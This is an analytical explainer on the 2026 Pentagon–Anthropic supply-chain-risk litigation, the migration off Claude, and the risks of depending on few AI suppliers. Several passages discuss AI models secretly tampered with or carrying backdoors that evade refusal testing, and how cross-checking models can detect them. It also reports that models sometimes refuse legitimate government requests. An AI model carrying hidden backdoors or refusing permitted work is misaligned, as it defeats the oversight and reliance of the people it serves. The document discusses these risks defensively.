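| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance, but the Constitution may | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
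| Effect | No contracts or subcontracts for national security systems | No contracts with the agency, and no subcontracts for its work |
| Review | Ordinary federal courts | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

According to Lawfare, Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into the Pentagon's classified networks. In its first instructions for using the law, issued in 2012, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". The newer law keeps much of the older law's wording but replaces "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". Most of the disagreement about the newer law concerns how much those changes matter.

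### Lin's ruling under the older statute

Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in Section 3252, the older statute. In her reading, the statute covers covert acts and hacks, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract negotiation. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on terms. The government argued that Anthropic's public hostility raised the risk that it would secretly poison a future model. Lin found no explanation in the record of how such hostility would lead to sabotage.

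The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress or its own rules required. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of one. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees without the required explanation. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Michael replied that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for AI risk, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. The government admitted to procedural errors and called them harmless.

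On the constitutional claims, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The second finding matters for security as well as fairness, because Michael's memo rested mainly on the claim, since abandoned, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. With a few days' notice, Anthropic would probably have exposed this mistake before the Pentagon ordered its staff and contractors to act on it.

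Lin also thought the stated reason was a pretext. Besides Michael's friendly email, she pointed to the government's later work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos by April. This is good evidence that parts of the government did not fear sabotage by Anthropic, although the NSA might accept a risk in defensive cyber work that a commander would not accept in a weapon.

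Her order cancelled the designation and barred agencies from carrying out the president's directive. It left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling under the newer one

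Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as not requiring a bad motive. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The D.C. Circuit listed examples of Anthropic training restrictions into Claude, including training it to refuse help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and to follow a written constitution of values. The majority added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users.

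Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote switch. The majority accepted that this protected the installed version, but pointed out that Anthropic shapes every new version and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

The judges were also much more forgiving about procedure. They accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely, without examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor to see whether a milder measure would do. They also held that any error in giving notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting material on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. That reasoning considerably weakens the notice requirement. An official who has announced a final decision is unlikely to reverse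 it, so a later refusal to reconsider could excuse almost any failure to give notice beforehand.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it meant subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces limits the government dislikes. She did not address the free speech claim because she had already found that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

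Each side has a reasonable textual argument. Congress wrote "any person", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But courts often read a general word at the end of a list as covering things similar to the specific ones before it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's words describe different threats.

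The majority's reading also implies that every leading developer "manipulates" its product, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The definition would then do little to distinguish risky suppliers from safe ones. The main limits on the Pentagon would be the requirements to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and the majority accepted a thin explanation for both findings.

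The two rulings are compatible on the statutory questions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts contradict each other on the constitutional claims.

### Was it the contract or the criticism?

The D.C. Circuit decided the free speech question by looking at the order of events, in a passage quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it more work. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause, so the majority concluded that the refusal prompted the designation.

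Lin reversed the argument, pointing out that the two limits had also been in place for years and that the Pentagon had cleared and praised Anthropic during that time. Nobody in the record raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memo then listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

Neither sequence shows whether the advocacy or the limits provoked the Pentagon, because both were old. The new developments in early 2026 were Hegseth's January policy and Anthropic's public defiance of it. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a business decision and a political argument, so its timing cannot settle the question either. Michael's memo cites both the contract terms and the publicity.

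The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin, once she had found that speech was a substantial motive, required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Because the evidence is mixed, the side that carries the burden is likely to lose.

The scope of the measures is better evidence than their timing. The Pentagon would very probably have dropped a supplier that quietly refused an essential clause. A quiet refusal is much less likely to have led to a ban on Claude in every federal agency and an order to the whole defence industry to shun the company. This supports Lin on the measures of 27 February, but it is weaker evidence about the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed, which covers only the Pentagon's own supply chain.

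### Can a commander depend on a supplier with limits?

The Pentagon's case begins with operational needs. A warship, for example, might use a model to help defend itself against fast attack boats. In a mass attack, the crew might have 90 seconds to respond, and the captain might want the system to fire without waiting for approval of each shot. If the model came with a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, the captain would need to know beforehand whether the ban covered this. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin fairly described this as an offer to make exceptions, but the captain would not have time to call.

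Supplier limits can also be criticised as undemocratic, because voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's leadership. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers. If four developers each wrote their own limits, an officer using Maven would have to know which company's model produced each answer and what that company allowed.

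The record supports some of this case. A vague contract term can leave a user unsure, and models do refuse legitimate requests. But the two limits in dispute were only contract terms, so they could not have stopped Claude on the ship. A breach would have led to a legal dispute afterwards or to Anthropic refusing to supply the next version. The best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that outside the negotiations government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

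Refusals that come from training are also fairly easy to find before a model enters service. If a new version refused 2 per cent of a certain kind of request, 300 independent test prompts of that kind would have about a 99.8 per cent chance of producing at least one refusal (1 − 0.98^300). A backdoor with a secret trigger could pass the same test, but when a supplier openly states its limits, testers know which kinds of request to try.

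The worry about new versions is more serious. The Pentagon can reject a version that refuses too much and keep the old one, but the old one gradually becomes outdated. That is a good reason not to build a critical system around a supplier whose limits conflict with the mission. But the Pentagon can respond by buying from someone else, so the conflict does not by itself show that the supplier is a security threat.

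The government replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin pointed to a regulation that bars contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has debarred. But debarment has its own requirements, and the regulation exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which might include an ordinary Claude subscription, so these powers do leave a gap. The Pentagon could still have tried to close it by writing into its contracts that certain systems must not depend on models with use restrictions, and the record contains no explanation of why that would have failed.

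### Can open limits amount to sabotage?

Anthropic's best argument is that a saboteur depends on deception. A customer who reads that a product may not be used for two purposes can accept the terms, negotiate or choose another supplier, but the victim of a backdoor can do none of these because the backdoor is hidden. Manufacturers also state limits on other military equipment, such as an engine's maximum temperature, and an air force would want to know that limit before flying.

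The comparison with engine makers works well for autonomous warfare, where Anthropic was warning that its product was not reliable enough. It works less well for surveillance, because part of that limit was a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and a software company has no special authority on that question. Anthropic's limits were also contractual, whereas an air force can choose to run an engine too hot in an emergency without breaking a contract. Anthropic could have put its engineering concerns in a warning, as engine makers do, but it considered the limits essential to its purpose as a company and would not leave the decision to the customer.

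Anthropic's claim that it cannot access a deployed model held up, so the government turned to the risk from new versions. It argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a new version to reflect the company's moral views, whatever the contract said. The Pentagon said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes but did not claim to have found any.

The government's new theory is also hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's account. If the danger was that Anthropic might secretly tamper whatever the contract said, signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed it, and Lin read the government as conceding this in its filing. Yet the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it would not sign. The Pentagon could answer that the refusal showed how far Anthropic would go to impose its values, but a company that wanted to deceive the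 Pentagon would have had good reason to sign.

Anthropic's position also has a weakness. The company says that training gives Claude its values and character, so it cannot also claim to be a neutral supplier of parts. Claude's values will affect how each new model responds to military requests, including in ways nobody wrote into a contract. Every developer's models have this problem, and at the hearing in May it seemed to trouble the judges more than anything particular to Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried about an unpredictable model and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

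On this record, the Pentagon had reasonable grounds for not relying on Anthropic but poor grounds for calling it a likely saboteur. Just Security similarly argues that judges should defer to a military judgement that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but apply more scrutiny when an agency uses a security label to punish public advocacy.

### What other suppliers and contractors face

Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) gave a large technology trade association's worried response on the day of the ruling. A developer that now wants Pentagon work will probably accept "any lawful use" or decline to bid. Negotiating an exception has become much riskier, because the developer could now lose more than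 one contract.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The damage spread beyond defence, with more than 100 business customers contacting the company about the measures and one partner switching to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. These figures come from Anthropic, which needed to prove harm, but a smaller developer with fewer civilian customers could well fail under the same pressure.

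Suppliers may also become less candid. A defence agency benefits when a developer tells it that a model is not reliable enough to choose targets alone. If the developer fears such a warning will look like an attempt at a veto, it may soften the warning or leave the agency to discover the problem. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by stating that technical warnings, as opposed to contractual bans, will never count towards a designation.

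Contractors have a more immediate difficulty in working out where they may still use Claude. In the California case, the Justice Department made three statements about the older statute, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley:

- The designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a specific Pentagon project.
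- Contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies.
- They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

Those statements concerned the designation that Lin has since cancelled and may not describe the surviving one, which rests on a broader law. The Pentagon's chief information officer had also ordered in March that the prohibition apply to all current and future defence contracts. Lawyers at Blank Rome therefore suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. That is the safest course legally, though neither ruling forbids a company from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A contractor that can reliably separate its defence work from the rest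 has less reason to stop using them entirely.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either through the same three judges or before the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out the company's four arguments. First, Anthropic says the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no evidence of hostility. Second, it says the Pentagon skipped the advance notice that Congress required and justified this with a single sentence about urgency. Third, it argues that an American company received less protection than the court has given to alleged foreign terrorist organisations. Fourth, it says the majority disregarded the Pentagon's statements about Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology.

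The argument about notice may be the easiest for other judges to accept. In August, a different D.C. Circuit panel held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. The panel refused to presume that an earlier response would have made no difference. A month later, the majority in Anthropic's case reached nearly the opposite conclusion on that point.

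Former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the petition on 20 October, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and appeals courts grant few such petitions, but a split panel and a conflicting ruling elsewhere improve the odds. If the full court takes the case, it would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

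The California case could continue separately. The government appealed Lin's temporary order of 26 March to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The government had 60 days from the final judgment to appeal against the August ruling. Neither of Bot Mutiny's October reports mentions such an appeal, though one cites WIRED's expectation that both rulings could face years of further litigation.

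## Replacing a supplier and depending on few of them

While the courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Anthropic, Pentagon staff and contractors had to remove Claude from their systems. The process took seven months and is the fullest public record of a defence ministry replacing an AI model it already relied on. The conditions were fairly favourable, because installed copies kept working, the Pentagon set its own deadline, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. An agency whose supplier went bankrupt, or that found a backdoor in its main model, might have only days to switch.

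### The 180-day order

In February 2026 the Pentagon had few replacements for Claude. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described Claude as the only model on the military's classified systems. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) counted two, but only Claude was among the most capable models at the time. A defence official told Defense One that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on AWS, which provides the largest share of the Pentagon's cloud for military operations. Another official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the other developers were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

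Hegseth's announcement of 27 February allowed six months, until 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo giving commanders 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. That moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April she signed a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). In the second memo she no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk, possibly because Judge Lin had blocked one of the two designations a week earlier.

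The March memo allowed exemptions and told officials to start with critical systems such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, The Star reported. Starting there makes sense if Claude might be sabotaged. But engineers usually practise a migration on systems where mistakes matter least, and the memo's sequence meant migrating critical systems without that practice.

The instruction also took a long time to reach the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent a formal notice to its contractors on 9 July, though it had apparently told some of them earlier. Contractors had to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove all the products by 1 September. A contractor that first heard from the July notice had 54 days to remove them.

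### Finding every copy

The Pentagon did not know how much it used Claude. In February it was reportedly asking its commands to describe their use. Contractors had more difficulty finding where they used it, because software companies build on one another's products and a user may not realise that an application sends queries to Claude.

In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations told the appeals court that, under the contracting rules, an exclusion of this kind applies to anything a company uses in performing the contract. Some of their members had to consider re-engineering their products, and they had no clear guidance on work that Claude had helped to produce. The associations were supporting Anthropic, but the ambiguity is real. A program that calls Claude stops working properly without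 it, whereas one that Claude helped to write runs just as well after the programmer switches to another tool. Rewriting the second kind would cost money without removing any dependence. An AI bill of materials would identify the first kind of program but probably not the second.

### Why a successor does not simply slot in

Installing a different model is quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Reworking everything that people have built around the old model takes longer.

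Prompts written for one model may not work with another, because staff write them by trial and error and keep the wording that works with a particular model. If a program asks for a unit, a place and a date, separated by commas, a new model that adds a polite opening sentence could break the program even though its answer is correct. The risk is greater in long workflows. If each of ten linked steps has a 90 per cent chance of working unchanged with the new model, the whole chain has a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10). Maven contained many prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one source told Air Force Times (2026) that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

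Sources also told Defense One that operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and work out again how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely.

Test results for the old model don't apply to its replacement, and neither does what users have learned about the old model's mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worries that people will keep checking for Claude's errors while its replacement makes different ones. For example, two models might each get 50 of the same 1,000 questions wrong but share only ten errors. They would have the same score, but users who had learned to watch for the first model's mistakes would be on guard for only a fifth of the second's.

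The replacement also needs accreditation. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Cleared hosting and a ready set of tests would shorten the process, but the Pentagon had put little effort into preparing a second model for classified work before the dispute.

### What the switch cost

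The Pentagon does not appear to have published the total cost of replacing Claude. In March, staff described losing time. One official told Air Force Times that colleagues were using Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the data searches that Claude had done. Developers missed Claude Code. Some staff delayed the switch because they were still building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly in the hope of a settlement. Contractors had to decide whether to commit fully to another developer or stay able to switch back quickly.

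The pace varied even among users of the same platform. By 20 March the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Three days earlier Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had said it would take more than a month even to start moving the operations in Iran to another system, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

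On 10 September Emil Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon was saying it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, then said on television that the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

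So the move took less time than Saunders had feared and fell within the range that Defense One's sources gave, from three months to a year or more. How well the replacements work is much less certain. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok far faster. But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir profits when customers believe they can switch models easily. If the Pentagon installed no new versions of Claude after March, users were also comparing new models with an old one. In March, an IT contractor complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A side-by-side test on the same tasks would be better evidence than any of these remarks, but the Pentagon has not released one.

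The ban may also have an exception. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos in June, and a presidential memorandum that month allowed a waiver for it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). It is unclear whether the agency had stopped by October or whether the Pentagon's statement left Mythos out.

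### Four ways to reduce dependence

Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since that model might have fallen behind its rivals. In the June memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump directed agencies to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors and to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system that troops depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing processes.

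Summaries differ on whether agencies must end contracts with a company that repeatedly restricts the government's use of its AI. The Council on Foreign Relations described this as a requirement, while MeriTalk reported that agencies may do so. Either rule shrinks the pool of suppliers, because the Pentagon can have several only if several developers accept the same terms.

Buying from several developers is one of four main ways to depend less on any one of them. The scores below are rough judgements from 1 (worst for the agency) to 5 (best), so a high score for tampering means less exposure to it, and a high score for cost means a cheaper option. A single commercial supplier is included for comparison.

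| Approach | Capability | Control | Exposure to tampering | Cost | Speed of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One commercial supplier | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Several suppliers at once | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Open-weight model run by the agency | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Government-owned model | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Right to keep a frozen copy | 4 at first, then falling | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Adding up the rows would be misleading, because a targeting system and a drafting tool need different things.

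**Using several suppliers** lets the agency choose the best model for each task and credibly threaten to leave any one of them. Most of the extra cost is in testing. If each developer releases a model every eight weeks and a full test takes one team six weeks, a single team can keep up with one developer. Three developers create 18 weeks of testing every eight weeks, which requires three teams. A contract with a second developer is of little help as a backup if its model has no accreditation and nobody has tried the agency's prompts on it.

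A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model that an agency already holds, but an enemy can study the same weights. American bans and restrictions on Chinese models rule out or discourage some of the most capable open-weight models. The agency still depends on the developer to release a successor. An agency that uses Nemotron depends on Nvidia for both the model and the chips, since Nvidia designs most AI chips.

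**A government-owned model** offers the most control over data, staff and weights, though its builders would still use outside software and probably text from the web. The obstacle is capability. Swiss public universities showed with Apertus, released in 2025, that a public body can train a respectable language model and document its training data in detail, but Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models. The approach works much better for narrow tasks. A ministry could reasonably train and own a sonar or vehicle classifier, because its own recordings are more useful for that than a huge collection of web pages.

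A frozen copy of the model is the cheapest protection against a supplier that fails or walks away. The contract has to give the agency the weights, the tokeniser, the settings and the software that loads the model, as well as the right to run the copy after the contract ends and to move it to another host. The agency also needs enough suitable chips. Because the copy becomes outdated, it is best used for a year or so while the agency arranges an orderly replacement. A copy would not have helped the Pentagon in 2026, because the Pentagon itself ordered Anthropic's working model out of service.

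For general work, it would be sensible for most agencies to have two commercial models, with tested prompts for each and the right to keep both. Open-weight models make more sense for isolated sites and for tasks that require changing the weights.

### Allies who depend on American suppliers

An ally that buys from four American developers still depends on the US government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. PBS News Hour called the move unprecedented and reported that Anthropic said the administration had cited unspecified national security concerns. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

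US export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, even inside the United States, so a company that sells access to an AI model to millions of people cannot easily comply by blocking a few countries. An allied ministry that uses a controlled model over a network could lose access immediately, and one with an installed copy could lose updates and support.

An earlier American rule would have given allies more certainty. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but largely exempted companies from 18 close partners, including Britain and France. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

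The United States has also cut off an important partner's data before, when it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery for several days in March 2025 during a political dispute. Allied forces have since become more reliant on American AI. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven for its operational command that spring, so a decision in Washington about the company's exports could affect the alliance's shared picture of a battlefield.

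Britain has mostly tried to secure access to American technology hosted on British soil. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that Britain's three main intelligence agencies would keep classified material on AWS's cloud in British data centres. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract for an isolated version of Google's cloud. It also agreed a partnership with Palantir worth up to £750 million over five years. These arrangements protect data and would keep installed software running for a while, but new models would still come from American companies under American law. The AI Security Institute's early access to developers' models gives Britain warning of their risks but no right to be supplied with them.

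Britain has put less money into alternatives. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips for researchers to use. These resources are enough to train useful specialised models, but commercial developers spend far more on their leading models.

France has gone further towards a supplier of its own. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the Paris developer Mistral, covering all the armed forces and several public research bodies. The models run on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry had already created a defence AI agency in 2024 and ordered a classified supercomputer. France accepts models that generally score below the best American ones so that Washington cannot order its supplier to stop. Its independence is limited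 because the American company HPE helped to build the supercomputer and the most advanced chips still come from Taiwan.

Smaller allies cannot afford this. They could get some of the benefit by buying from both an American and a European developer, or by sharing the cost of testing and hosting an open-weight model.

### Do more suppliers make an agency less safe?

Every additional supplier brings its own staff, labelling companies and software packages, and a hostile state needs to compromise only one of these to get in. If each developer has a 2 per cent chance a year of a serious compromise, independent of the others, an agency that uses four developers has a 7.8 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.98^4). Vetting may also get worse, because each company gets less attention if the number of examiners stays the same. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic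 alone, and by May 2026 eight companies had agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks.

This is a good argument against signing up every willing developer, but a weaker one against having two or three, because the harm depends on what the agency gives each one. If four models each handle a quarter of the agency's secrets, a compromise is about four times as likely but exposes a quarter as much. If every model can read everything, a compromise is still about four times as likely, and it exposes all the secrets. Having more suppliers clearly protects the agency better against loss of service. On the same assumptions, the chance that all four fail in one year is about 1 in 6 million.

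Using several models can also help an agency detect tampering that it would miss with only one. It can put an important question to two models from different developers and have an analyst examine any disagreement. A backdoor in one model is unlikely to be in the other, unless both learned it from the same source. Developers do share some sources. Mercor produced training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and developers collect much of the same web text, so the real chance of a joint failure is much higher than 1 in 6 million.

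The software that lets users switch between models needs at least as much vetting as the models do. LiteLLM, one such tool, holds the credentials for every service it connects, and attackers compromised it twice in 2026. Maven's users can now choose among several developers' models, but they reach all of them through Palantir. Replacing Palantir would mean moving the data, screens and working habits of more than 100,000 people, which would be far harder than replacing Claude. An agency that wants to be able to replace a supplier like Palantir needs its data in formats other companies can read, and a contractual right to take its prompts, workflows and test sets with it.
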